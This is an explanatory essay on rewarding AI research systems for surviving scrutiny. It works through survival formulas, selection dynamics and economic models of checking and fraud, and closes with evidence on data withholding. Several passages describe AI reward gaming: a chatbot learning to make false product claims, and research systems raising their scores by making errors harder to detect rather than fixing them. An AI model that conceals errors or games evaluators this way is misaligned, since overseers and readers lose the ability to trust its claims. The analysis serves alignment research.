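# Rewarding AI research for surviving scrutiny, and why this can favour claims that are hard to check

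## What does it mean to reward research for surviving scrutiny?

An AI research system is a program, usually built around a large language model, that does some or all of a scientist's work, from reading the literature and proposing a hypothesis to running the experiments and writing the paper. To improve such a system, developers need a way to score its output. One option is to publish the output and wait to see whether anyone finds a mistake. A *survival reward* is a training reward or selection rule that credits research output if nobody has flagged it within a set period. A *flag* is a recorded finding that a claim is wrong, for example a retraction or a failed attempt to rerun the code.

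Rewarding research for surviving scrutiny borrows from how scientists already treat the literature. They trust a result more if competent readers have had years to refute it and haven't than if it appeared last week. It is much less clear that a result deserves the same trust when it comes from an AI system optimised to produce results nobody corrects.

### One paper over two years

Suppose an AI system analyses the records of 3,000 hospital patients and writes a paper reporting that a marker in routine blood tests predicts who will respond to a common arthritis drug. Two journal reviewers ask for a clearer account of which patients the analysis left out, the system revises the text, and the journal publishes the paper six months after submission. Other groups cite it a few times. Two years after submission, the developers' scoring program searches for a correction, a retraction or a rerun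 that failed to reproduce the result. The paper scores 0 if the program finds any of these and 1 if it doesn't.

The marker may predict who responds, in which case nobody finds an error and the paper earns 1. Or the system may have counted some patients twice, which made a chance pattern look solid. If a statistician at another hospital gets the code and notices the duplicates, and the journal retracts the paper in month 19, the paper earns 0. If nobody reruns the analysis, or the hospital won't release the records, the mistake stays in the literature and the paper earns 1.

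A correct paper and a wrong paper that nobody has flagged get the same reward, because the scoring program searches the same databases and finds nothing against either. To tell them apart, the developers would need some further fact, such as whether anyone had tried to rerun the analysis.

Checkers also make mistakes. A *false flag* is a flag against a correct claim, and a sound paper that receives one loses its reward. Timing also matters, because if the journal had retracted the paper in month 30, the developers would already have rewarded it.

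### Why the signal is attractive

Some work can be checked immediately. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that developers can train models on mathematics and coding with known answers, unit tests or formal proof checkers, but that this method is hard to apply to open-ended tasks. Some AI research does have a measurable score. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes training a model to propose ideas, with the measured performance of each idea as the reward. The average reward rose during training, but the best reward did not, and the model converged on two ideas.

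Most research claims have no answer key of that sort. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a reward signal for research in general is hard, if not impossible, to define. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy" and gives the example of working out what a research paper implies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and less optimistic about conceptual work.

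Errors also tend to surface late. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) describes a 2020 OpenAI paper that presented an exact formula for how far a language model's output shifts when one samples several answers and keeps the best. The formula turned out to be only a loose upper bound, but later papers, one as recent as 2024, had built on it. Under a two-year survival reward, the 2020 paper would very likely have earned the full amount. A longer window would do better. The UK AISI paper gives some support for this, because it reports that in most fields later research often exposes mistakes that one experiment missed, though this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

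Experimental evidence suggests that late judgments can be better than early ones. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, using another language model in place of a human evaluator. When the evaluator rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' true utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and utility rose together. But a reader of the arthritis paper may never see anything comparable to what a shopper sees when using the television at home.

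Another reason to reward AI research for surviving scrutiny is accountability, since the reward would give an AI agent a consequence for an unreliable answer. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) observes that agents face no such consequence, while the risk to reputation and career constrains what human scientists claim.

### Training and selection

Developers can train a model on a score, usually by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Over many rounds, this shifts the model towards whatever raises the score, including behaviour its developers did not think of.

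A developer can apply a survival reward through selection alone, without using it to train a model's weights. For example, the developer might generate a hundred papers and submit the one that scores best, or compare two versions of a model and keep the one whose papers have had fewer corrections.

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used scores from a simulated peer review both to train a writing model and to select among its papers. They trained a reviewer model on about 4,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and their human reviews. The writing model then produced three drafts from each of a set of reading lists, and was trained to prefer the draft the reviewer model scored highest over the one it scored lowest. This reinforcement learning raised the average simulated score from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. Generating 100 papers and keeping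 the best raised it from 5.36 to 7.02, about seven times the gain from training.

The simulated reviewers scored those selected papers well above papers the conferences had accepted, which averaged 5.69. Human scores reversed that order, though the panel was small. Three experts gave the selected papers 4.8 on average, while accepted ICLR papers had received 6.4 from their own human reviewers. To save time, Weng and colleagues also had the model invent its experimental results during training, which they disclose, so the reward could not depend on whether any result was true.

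### What it takes to catch an error

The *error rate* *e* is the share of a system's claims that are wrong. The *detection probability* *d* is the chance that a wrong claim is flagged within the period. A system's survival record improves when either number falls.

Detection depends on attention and checkability. *Attention* is how likely it is that a competent checker examines the claim at all. A *checker* is any reader, reviewer, program or other AI model that looks for errors. *Checkability* is how likely a competent checker is to find an error that is present, given what the author has released. Suppose three versions of the arthritis paper each count the same patients twice, and each version has one potential checker. Then *d* is attention multiplied by checkability. The figures are invented for illustration.

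| Version of the paper | Attention | Checkability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely read, code and records released | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Widely read, neither released | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Hardly read, code and records released | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Readers can find duplicates only if the records are available and someone opens them. With many potential checkers the arithmetic is more complicated, but *d* is still zero whenever attention or checkability is zero. An *unverifiable claim*, one that the released material neither confirms nor refutes, has zero checkability. A checker can complain that the claim lacks support but has no grounds for recording it as wrong.

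### Where flags come from

Corrections and retractions are the most formal flags. A correction repairs a minor error in a paper that otherwise stands, while a retraction warns readers not to rely on the paper (Oppenlaender, 2026, *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*). Both leave a public record that a scoring program can look up. But Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the Retraction Watch database, estimates in WPR's *More published research should be debunked and retracted, watchdogs say* that journals retract only between one in 1,000 and one in 500 papers, and says that many papers that deserve retraction never get it. At that rate, a system with 1,000 papers would collect one or two retractions, too few to learn much from. He adds that about two-thirds of retractions concern misconduct, so honest mistakes like the double-counted patients make up only a minority.

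The retraction rate also varies by publisher. Across 46,087 retractions, Oppenlaender found 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320.02 at Hindawi, and argues that such figures reflect a publisher's willingness and capacity to act as well as the amount of misconduct. The median delay between publication and retraction ranged from weeks at some publishers to years at others. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found an average delay of about two and a half years across 15,461 retracted articles. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median of 18 months in that field, with 31% of retractions taking more than three years. The arthritis paper had been out for exactly 18 months when the scoring program ran its search, so by the rheumatology median, about half of eventual retractions would come later than that.

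Other flags arrive sooner. A reviewer may demonstrate an error before publication, which counts as a flag, though a low mark for novelty does not. Someone may rerun the released code and get different numbers. AI reviewers can do either job cheaply and on every paper, which pushes attention close to 1 but doesn't help with a paper whose data nobody can get. Instead of waiting for readers, a developer can also carry out an *audit*, a deliberate check of the system's claims at a known rate.

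### Who has proposed or used such rewards

Some systems reward research for reviewer approval. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, presents CycleResearcher as a leading example of using generated reviews as a reward. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) proposes a trained review agent as the quality signal inside AI research systems. *AppliedScientist* (2026) instead uses the signal to guide revision, with an AI reviewer commenting on real rejected papers and an AI scientist revising them over repeated rounds. In all three, the verdict comes at or near the time of writing.

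Falck and colleagues also judge work soon after it is done, but they judge replications, which are firmer evidence than a manuscript's appeal. They think peer-review-style judges have minimal ground truth to go on. They trained their agent, Faraday, to replicate figures from published papers, and gave the AI judge the original figure, the agent's code and the means to rerun it. The reward covers how faithfully the agent tested a claim from someone else's paper, but does not cover new claims.

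Citations are a slower signal. Tong and colleagues trained a judge to pick the more cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, then rewarded an idea generator according to the judge's preferences. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) takes a similar approach using citations per year. In the paper's own evaluation, the share of ideas rated impactful rose from 30.66% to 51.66%. Both rewards are based on uptake, and other researchers can cite a wrong paper for years. Kale and colleagues also removed the empirical results from each paper before training, so their reward model had no results to assess.

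Delayed rewards tied to correctness already exist in forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment that stores a model's prediction, looks up the outcome on a scheduled date and only then assigns the reward. *Future-as-Label* (2026) sets out a training method on the same principle. This approach could be applied to research without much trouble, but research claims are not guaranteed to be resolved. An election produces a winner on a known date whether or not anybody checks the forecast, whereas a claim about a blood marker can stay unresolved indefinitely, and a reward for survival counts the absence of a refutation in the claim's favour.

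In research itself, the most similar schemes are mostly proposals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) would hold an AI scientist's payment in escrow and release it in full only after an independent facility has reproduced the experiment. *Traxia* (2026), a design for a publishing system, gives work that nobody has tried to replicate a neutral reproducibility score of 0.5. Neither counts work as successful just because nobody has flagged a problem. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a society of AI agents, already running, in which agents register claims and others may challenge them with value at stake, but those claims concern future outcomes that anyone can verify.

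As far as the literature up to October 2026 shows, no published system trains on whether its own research claims stood uncorrected over the years. A developer could avoid that wait by training a model on old retraction records and using it to score new claims. Kale and colleagues scored new ideas immediately in a similar way, with a model trained on old citation counts. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) presents a language model for detecting retracted biomedical articles, but does not use it as a reward. For now, it is doubtful how well such a reward would work. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, reports on SCORE, a project that reran many published studies in the hope of giving science something like a credit score. Its researchers say that AI cannot yet reliably predict which findings hold up. A predictor trained on retraction records would also learn from data in which wrong papers that nobody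 caught have the same label as correct ones.

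## Why would this reward favour claims that are hard to check?

Suppose a system with error rate *e* and detection probability *d* publishes 1,000 claims. If checkers never flag a correct claim by mistake, the flagged share of all claims is *e* times *d*. The survival rate *S*, meaning the share of claims that earn the reward, is then

*S* = 1 − *e* · *d*

With an error rate of 0.30 and a detection probability of 0.50, the system makes 300 errors, checkers flag 150 of them, and *S* is 0.85. (Unsourced figures in this section are illustrative.) The number of flags halves if the system makes 150 errors instead of 300, or if it still makes 300 but checkers find only a quarter of them. Either way, checkers raise 75 flags and *S* rises to 0.925.

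| | Error rate *e* | Detection probability *d* | Survival rate *S* | Share of surviving claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.850 | 17.6% |
| Half the errors | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.925 | 8.1% |
| Half the detection | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.925 | 24.3% |

The last column shows the share of unflagged claims that are wrong. A reader who relies on an unflagged claim runs three times the risk of error if the system reached 0.925 by lowering detection. The reward doesn't depend on that column, so training or selection will favour whichever change is easier to make.

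Making an error harder to detect will often take less work than removing it. To remove the double-counted patients from the arthritis paper, the system has to find them, which takes extra checks and some skill. It can keep a statistician at another hospital from finding them just by leaving the patient records out of the release, which privacy rules may require anyway. Releasing usable data and code also takes work, so a system that does less of it saves effort and makes its claims more likely to survive scrutiny. The formula holds whether or not human authors who withhold data make more errors, which is a separate, empirical question.

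Lowering either the error rate or the detection probability also reduces the gain from lowering the other. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point raises *S* by *d* percentage points, so a system gains less from accuracy when its errors are harder to detect. At a detection probability of 0.05, a system that is wrong 30% of the time already survives at 0.985, and eliminating every error would add only 0.015. Similarly, a system with an error rate of 0.02 could gain at most 0.02 by concealing its errors completely. The habits a system has when training begins may therefore matter a good deal, because they could affect which factor falls first.

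### Correct claims gain from being uncheckable too

So far the formula leaves out false flags. Let *f* be their rate among correct claims that somebody checks, and assume that checks reach correct claims as often as they catch wrong ones. The survival rate becomes

*S* = 1 − *d* [*e* + (1 − *e*) *f*]

With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, a system that never makes an error has a survival rate of 0.95, while a system whose claims nobody can check has a rate of 1, even if all its claims are wrong.

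False flags also mean that the two routes no longer raise survival equally, and reducing detection now raises it more than reducing errors by the same proportion. In the earlier example, with *f* at 0.1, the starting survival rate is 0.815. Halving errors raises it to 0.883, while halving detection raises it to 0.908. For small changes, a one per cent cut in detection raises survival about 1.4 times as much as a one per cent cut in errors. At an error rate of 0.05, it raises survival 3.2 times as much. So a system that is already fairly accurate can still gain by avoiding detection, and that gain is larger relative to what it could gain from further accuracy.

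The rate at which checkers flag correct work will differ by field, and 0.1 is only a guess. The rate is unlikely to be zero where a failed replication counts as a flag, since good studies sometimes fail to replicate by chance.

### Selection without intent

This reward can favour opaque systems even if no system hides anything on purpose. Suppose a careful, open system has an error rate of 0.1 and its errors are detected with probability 0.8, while a careless, opaque system has an error rate of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1. The careful system survives scrutiny with probability 0.92 and the careless one with probability 0.96. If a developer starts with equal numbers of each and makes new copies in proportion to survival every round, the ratio of careless to careful copies grows by a factor of 0.96/0.92 per round. After 20 rounds the ratio is about 2.34 to 1, and the careless system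 makes up 70% of the population.

Over those 20 rounds, the average error rate rises from 25% to 31%, while the share of claims that checkers flag falls from 6% to 5.2%. A developer who tracked only the share flagged would conclude that the research was getting better.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, make a similar argument about human laboratories. Natural selection requires only variation, consequences for survival or reproduction, and inheritance. Laboratories vary in their methods, methods that lead to publications help researchers get jobs, and students learn methods from their supervisors. If poor methods lead to more publications, they can therefore spread even when every researcher is honest, as in the paper's model. AI systems rewarded for surviving scrutiny would meet the same conditions if versions differ in how much they release, if that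 affects their scores, and if developers build new versions from the ones that scored best.

The model has 100 labs. Each lab has a power, which is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and a level of effort. More effort lowers a lab's rate of false positives but slows its work. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and only positive results get published. At intervals a lab closes and a new one replaces it. The new lab copies, with small random changes, the methods of the lab with the highest accumulated payoff in a random sample of ten.

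The preprint *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) makes a simplified comparison between high-effort and low-effort labs, both with a power of 0.8. High-effort labs have a false-positive rate of 5% and begin an investigation in 62.5% of time steps, while low-effort labs have a false-positive rate of 20% and begin one in 76.5%. If one new hypothesis in ten is true, a high-effort lab will publish about 8 positive findings per 100 time steps, of which about 3 are false. A low-effort lab will publish about 20, of which about 14 are false, and so clearly comes out ahead when there is no replication.

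The preprint also tests whether replication would stop the decline, under conditions that strongly favour it. Labs could publish every replication for half the credit of a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed. When the simulation fixed replications at 50% of all studies, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

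As replication becomes more common, careful labs can end up with higher average payoffs than careless ones. But not every finding is replicated several times, so some careless labs avoid being caught, and they have the highest payoffs. Copying the top performer from a sample of labs therefore favours these lucky ones. A developer who generates a hundred papers and keeps the best-scoring one is selecting in the same way.

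The simulation differs from a survival reward because careless labs gain mainly by publishing more, and a lab cannot change the probability that others will replicate its work. It therefore shows that honest agents can drift towards poor methods even when errors carry a heavy penalty, but not that they drift towards concealment. The two-system example adds concealment by letting detection vary along with the error rate. If a developer gave a fixed reward for each surviving paper, a system could gain both from producing more papers and from having errors that are harder to detect.

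The decline isn't inevitable either. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) extends the model so that effort also helps a lab choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Quality collapsed in simulations where the share of available hypotheses that were true was fixed at 1% or at 25%. It held up in simulations where a lab could move from 1% towards 25% by putting in effort. When quality is already high, a lab that puts in less effort tests worse hypotheses, rejects more of them, and publishes less.

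The low-quality outcome remains possible in this version, so where a population ends up depends on where it starts. The good outcome also needs methods that can be made accurate enough. With those hypotheses and no replication, it is stable only if maximum effort can reduce the false-positive rate to about 8% or lower. Applied to a survival reward, Stewart and Plotkin's result suggests that care can persist if it also increases something else that is rewarded. Rewarding survival alone gives care no such second benefit, and making a claim easy to check lowers the score.

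### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists have studied a version of this problem in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may put more effort into the basic skills on the test and less into encouraging curiosity or clear writing, which the test doesn't cover.

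In the model, the employer chooses how much to pay for each unit of measured performance. Call the value of a little more effort on the measured task B₁ and the value of a little more on the unmeasured task B₂. The best rate of pay is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

Here C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks don't interfere, C₁₂ is zero and the second term vanishes. If they compete for the same hours, the best rate falls. It is zero when unmeasured work is worth twice as much as measured work and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, and it can also be negative.

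Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

A survival reward measures the absence of flags and leaves out other work, such as getting claims right where nobody will look and releasing material that lets others check. The incentives are worse than the teacher's in one respect. A teacher who spends an hour on curiosity loses only what that hour would have added to test scores, but a system that releases its data makes flags more likely and so lowers its expected reward. The model also covers a closer parallel, in which an employee can alter the performance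 measure itself, for example by manipulating accounting figures. If such manipulation wastes resources, the employer does best to weaken the incentive.

The comparison has limits, because a model in training doesn't get tired or take pleasure in its work. A fixed wage also has no direct counterpart, since a reward that never varies gives the training algorithm no signal to learn from. But a strong reward on one quantity still draws resources away from others that compete with it. A developer could respond by giving survival under scrutiny a small weight alongside other training signals, or by restricting what the system may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as a substitute for incentive pay, and find them most useful where performance is hard to measure.

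### When checkers decide whether to check

The formula has so far treated *d* as given, but in practice checkers are people with other things to do, and they check when they expect it to be worth their time. *Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) models this as a game between a scientist who publishes a paper and a colleague who may verify it. The scientist chooses between careful work, which is always sound, and careless work, which is only sometimes sound. Checking takes effort, and the colleague gains only by finding a flaw. A check always shows whether the paper is sound. If the colleague exposes a flaw, the scientist loses the whole value of the publication.

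Suppose the scientist gains 10 points from a publication and loses 2 points by working carefully rather than carelessly. Careless work is sound half the time. The colleague loses 1 point by checking the work and gains 4 points by finding a flaw.

If colleagues check a share *q* of papers, a careless scientist loses the publication with probability 0.5*q*, an average loss of 5*q*. Careful work lowers the scientist's payoff by 2, so the two choices are equally good when *q* is 0.4. If colleagues checked more than 40% of papers, every scientist would be careful and checking would be a waste of time. If they checked less, every scientist would be careless and checking would be well worth doing. Checking a paper lowers a colleague's payoff by 1 and finding a flaw raises it by 4, so colleagues are indifferent between checking and not checking when a quarter of papers are unsound.

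In equilibrium, 25% of papers are unsound and colleagues check 40% of papers, so they catch unsound work in 10% of all papers. In general, the unsound share equals the effort of checking divided by the benefit a colleague gets from catching unsound work. The checked share equals the extra effort of careful work divided by the product of the publication's value and the chance that careless work is unsound.

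This holds only while checking can be worthwhile. If every scientist is careless, half the papers are unsound and a check yields 2 on average. If a checker has to give up more than 2 to do it, nobody checks, so nobody has a reason to be careful.

| Setting | Unsound papers | Papers that colleagues check | Papers caught as unsound | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 8% | 92% |
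| Checking costs 1 | 25% | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Checking costs 1.9 | 47.5% | 40% | 19% | 81% |
| Checking costs 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Checking costs 1, and confirming a sound paper earns 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Survival falls as checking gets harder, then jumps to 100% once colleagues stop checking, even though half of all papers are then unsound. Survival is also 100% in the bottom row, which uses an extension of the game in which colleagues earn something for confirming good work. There they check everything, so scientists are always careful and there are no flaws to find. Because the survival rate is the same in both cases, a reader can tell them apart only by the share of papers that colleagues check. Kiri and colleagues conclude that an absence of exposed flaws may be a cause for concern about a field.

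Scientists in the game do not choose how hard their work is to check, but the payoffs show why they might want to. If careless work counts as zero effort, a scientist earns 8 on average when colleagues sometimes check, and 10 once they have stopped. A scientist could therefore justify giving up as much as 2, which equals the extra effort of careful work, to raise the effort of checking from 1 to 3. Raising it to only 1.9 would bring no gain, because colleagues would still check 40% of papers. In this model, concealment benefits scientists when it makes checking hard enough that colleagues stop.

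The effort needed to check a claim depends partly on the subject. Kiri and colleagues compare the effort an outsider needs to check a result with the effort the scientist needs to make sure of it. They expect the outsider to need less effort for theorems, which one counterexample can refute, and more where the scientist has private information or know-how. Access to the original data reduces the outsider's effort. With the figures above, raising the effort of checking from 1 to 3 takes it from half the effort of careful work to one and a half times as much.

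In the game, a developer can't make research more reliable by increasing the reward for survival. If the publication value doubles to 20, colleagues need to check only 20% of papers to keep scientists indifferent. The unsound share stays at 25%, but colleagues now catch unsound work in 5% of all papers instead of 10%, so survival rises from 90% to 95%.

More checkers don't necessarily help either. Suppose two colleagues could each check the paper and would share the credit if both did. Each checks about 23% of papers, so the chance that somebody checks stays at 40%. Because the credit is worth less on average, colleagues check only when they expect more flaws, and the share of unsound papers rises to about 28%. The threshold doesn't change, so if checking costs 3, nobody checks however many potential checkers there are. Kiri and colleagues also find that two researchers who repeatedly take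 turns as author and checker may tacitly stop checking each other if each cares enough about future rounds.

The paper deduces these results from assumptions, and it proposes empirical tests but doesn't run them. The assumption that seems least likely to hold for AI research is that checkers weigh effort against benefit as colleagues do. An automated reviewer that reads every paper won't check less when the reward for publication goes up.

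### Fraud and the choice of topic

An author can also affect detection by choosing what to work on. In *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct*, Lacetera and Zirulia (2011) study a game in which a scientist first chooses between radical research, which could yield a major discovery, and incremental research, which adds a little to existing knowledge. The project then succeeds or fails, and only the scientist knows which. After a failure, the scientist can give up or fake the results. A journal accepts the paper with a fixed probability, and a reader decides whether to examine it closely enough to expose any fraud.

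If readers have little to gain from exposing fraud, or if checking takes a lot of effort, they never check, and the scientist fakes the results of every failed project. Otherwise, readers check some papers, and the scientist fakes the results of some failed projects. There is no equilibrium without fraud, because if scientists were always honest, readers would have no reason to check, and faking would be safe.

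In Lacetera and Zirulia's model, for a range of parameter values, fraud is more common in incremental research but readers detect it more often in radical research. In one numerical example, a scientist who does incremental research publishes a faked paper with probability 0.12 and is never caught, because no reader checks. For radical research, the probability is between 0.09 and 0.10, and readers check about 56% of published papers. An observer who counted only exposed frauds would conclude that all the misconduct was in radical research. Similarly, Lacetera and Zirulia expect famous scientists to commit more undetected fraud than average ones, because readers assume that famous scientists' projects succeed.

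Making papers easier to check for fraud never increases undetected fraud if the scientist keeps doing the same type of research, but it can if the scientist switches. In another example, readers at first check neither radical nor incremental papers. The scientist expects a payoff of 20 from radical research and 14 from incremental research, so they choose radical research and publish an undetected fake with probability 0.24. Then both types become slightly easier to check. Readers start to check radical papers, which cuts the expected payoff from radical research to 0.8, but they still don't find incremental papers worth checking. The scientist switches to incremental research, and the probability of an undetected fake rises to 0.27.

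Harsher punishment also has disappointing results. Where readers check some papers, a larger penalty for exposed fraud doesn't change the amount of faking but reduces checking, because a smaller chance of exposure is enough to deter the scientist. If the penalty for radical fraud in the first example doubled, readers would check about 39% of papers instead of 56%. A developer who raised the penalty for each flag to strengthen a survival reward could run into the same problem if the checkers were readers who respond to incentives.

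The game covers deliberate fabrication but not honest mistakes, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often an AI system would be wrong. However, a system can shift topics without being dishonest. If it tries many topics and receives more reward on the ones that few people read, it will produce more work on those topics, whether or not it internally represents the reason.

### When the pull disappears

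If an author cannot change *d*, the only way to raise *S* is to make fewer errors. Suppose the developer audits half of all claims at random, with access to the system's complete logs, code and data, and bases the score only on these audits. If each audit finds any error that is present, *S* is 1 − 0.5*e* whatever the system chooses to publish. The access is as important as the audit rate, because if auditors saw only the released material, the author could still make the audited claims hard to check.

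Lacetera and Zirulia find a related result when a journal editor commits to random checks before publication. Fraud disappears if the editor's checking rate is at least B/(B + P), where B is the scientist's benefit from publishing and P is the penalty for exposure. In the first example, this threshold is about 56% for radical research and 67% for incremental research. At lower rates, the editor's checks can increase undetected fraud, because readers expect less fraud to remain and so check less themselves.

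An audit that covers fewer claims still sets a minimum detection rate. Suppose full-access audits catch 20% of a system's errors and readers catch half of the rest, so 60% are detected. A system with an error rate of 30% then has a survival score of 0.82. It could raise that score to 0.94 by hiding everything from readers, so the reward still favours claims that are hard to check. To score above 0.94, it would have to make fewer errors.

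Accuracy can also be the better choice when hiding errors takes more effort than avoiding them. Without false flags, cutting errors by one per cent is worth the same as cutting detection by one per cent, so the better choice is whichever takes less effort. With false flags, cutting detection is worth more, so it must take more than 1.4 or 3.2 times as much effort, the factors given earlier, before accuracy is the better choice.

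A developer can discourage withholding by, for example, deducting 0.1 from the score of any paper without data and code. If withholding cuts the chance of detecting an error from 0.50 to 0.25, it raises a system's expected score by 0.25 × *e*, where *e* is the system's error rate. At an error rate of 0.30 the gain is 0.075, which is less than the penalty, so withholding lowers the score. At an error rate of 0.60 the gain is 0.15, so withholding still raises it. A flat penalty therefore deters the more accurate systems first, and the systems that still withhold are those with the most errors to hide. A reward that depends on how hard each claim was tested would have to account for this difference between systems.

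## Do researchers who withhold data make more errors?

Readers have two reasons to distrust a paper whose authors won't release their data. The *carelessness hypothesis* is that authors who withhold data make more errors than authors who share their data. The *detection hypothesis* is that checkers find fewer errors in a paper when they lack its data. In the survival formula, carelessness would raise the error rate *e*, while missing data would lower the detection probability *d*. A lower *d* is enough by itself to make withholding data advantageous.

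Corrections and retractions can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because their number depends on both *e* and *d*. Testing the carelessness hypothesis requires a kind of error that is equally easy to find with or without the data, while testing the detection hypothesis requires giving a checker the data for papers that readers would normally see without them.

### Errors that readers can find without the data

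Psychologists usually report a statistical test with three numbers. The test statistic measures how far the data differ from what we would expect if there were no effect, and the degrees of freedom reflect the size and design of the study. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05.

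The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so any reader can recalculate it. A *consistency error* is a printed p-value that doesn't match the other two numbers. A *decision error* is a consistency error that changes whether the result counts as significant.

Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, give the example F(1, 88) = 3.07, p = .02. F is the test statistic, and 1 and 88 are its degrees of freedom. When the first of these is 1, F is the square of another common statistic, t, so t is the square root of 3.07, or about 1.75. With 88 degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a t at least that far from zero 8.3% of the time, so the correct p-value is .083, not .02. F would have to be about 3.95 for a p-value of .05, and about 5.6 for .02.

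This is a decision error, because .02 is significant and .083 is not. In a milder example, F(1, 78) = 9.10 appears with p < .001, but the correct value is .0035. That is a consistency error, but the result is significant either way.

Checkers can find a consistency error using only the published paper, so withholding data does not hide it. If papers without shared data contain more of these errors, the difference must come from the authors or from the kind of paper they write. But many consistency errors are typing slips, and a paper with none can still have serious mistakes in its data or analysis.

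### The original finding

Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, used these errors to compare authors who had shared data with authors who hadn't. Their study built on a 2005 request for the data behind 141 papers in four American Psychological Association journals, made to see how much outliers affected the results. All the corresponding authors had signed a statement that they would share data for such purposes, but 73% did not.

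For the 2011 study, Wicherts and his co-authors took 49 papers from two of the four journals, one on personality and social psychology and one on learning, memory and cognition. Authors in these journals had shared data more often than those in the other two, and nobody had refused on ethical or proprietary grounds. Twenty-one of the 49 authors had sent data. Of the other 28, 13 never replied, 12 promised to send data later but still hadn't six years later, and three said they had lost the data or lacked the time to prepare them.

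The 49 papers contained 1,148 results reported as significant. Five students who didn't know which authors had shared data checked the extraction by independently collecting 495 test statistics and degrees of freedom, and the original extraction was 99.4% accurate. Wicherts and colleagues also allowed for rounding. For example, recalculating the p-value for t(15) = 2.3, p = .034 gives .036. They didn't count this as an error, because the unrounded t could be anywhere from 2.25 to 2.35, which gives p-values from .033 to .040.

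There were 49 consistency errors, affecting 4.3% of the results. In 47 of them, the printed p-value was too small, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. Papers without shared data contained 51% of the results but 36 of the 49 errors, including 28 of the 32 larger errors that affected the second decimal place. A regression that adjusted for the number of results in each paper and their average p-value estimated 56% fewer errors in papers whose authors had shared data.

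Ten of the 49 errors were decision errors. They came from seven papers, none of whose authors had shared data. If decision errors were unrelated to sharing, there would be about a 1.4% chance that all seven papers fell among the 28 without shared data, and a 0.1% chance that all seven fell among the 21 with shared data. The sum of these is the p-value that Wicherts and colleagues report, .015. With so few papers, the result depends heavily on each one. If authors had shared data for even one of the seven, the same test would have given a p-value of about .11.

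Papers whose authors withheld their data also had weaker evidence. Among results reported as significant, 16.7% had p-values between .03 and .05 in these papers, compared with 9.1% in papers with shared data. Results this close to .05 are more likely to lose significance under a slightly different analysis, so withholding the data made it harder to check the results that most needed rechecking.

Authors may have withheld data because they feared what a reanalysis would expose. Wicherts and colleagues point out that careful researchers may keep their files in better order, and so make fewer reporting errors and have data ready to send. They cite a survey of 192 Dutch psychologists in which only a third said they archived their data, most of them just on a computer, disc or shelf. Both explanations fit the carelessness hypothesis, but only the first implies that authors suspected their own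 mistakes.

### Three larger studies of published data

*Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology* (Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, 2017) looked for the same link in much larger samples. The team, which again included Wicherts, used statcheck, a program that finds tests reported in the standard format and recalculates their p-values. They recorded whether the data had appeared with each article instead of asking authors for it. They expected authors who planned to publish their data to double-check their results first.

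The team first compared two similar journals on decision making. *Judgment and Decision Making* started encouraging authors to submit data in 2011, while the other journal had no such policy. The average share of an article's results with a consistency error rose from 9.7% to 11.0% in the journal with the policy and fell from 9.1% to 7.0% in the other. Both changes went against the team's prediction, but the difference between them could easily have been chance.

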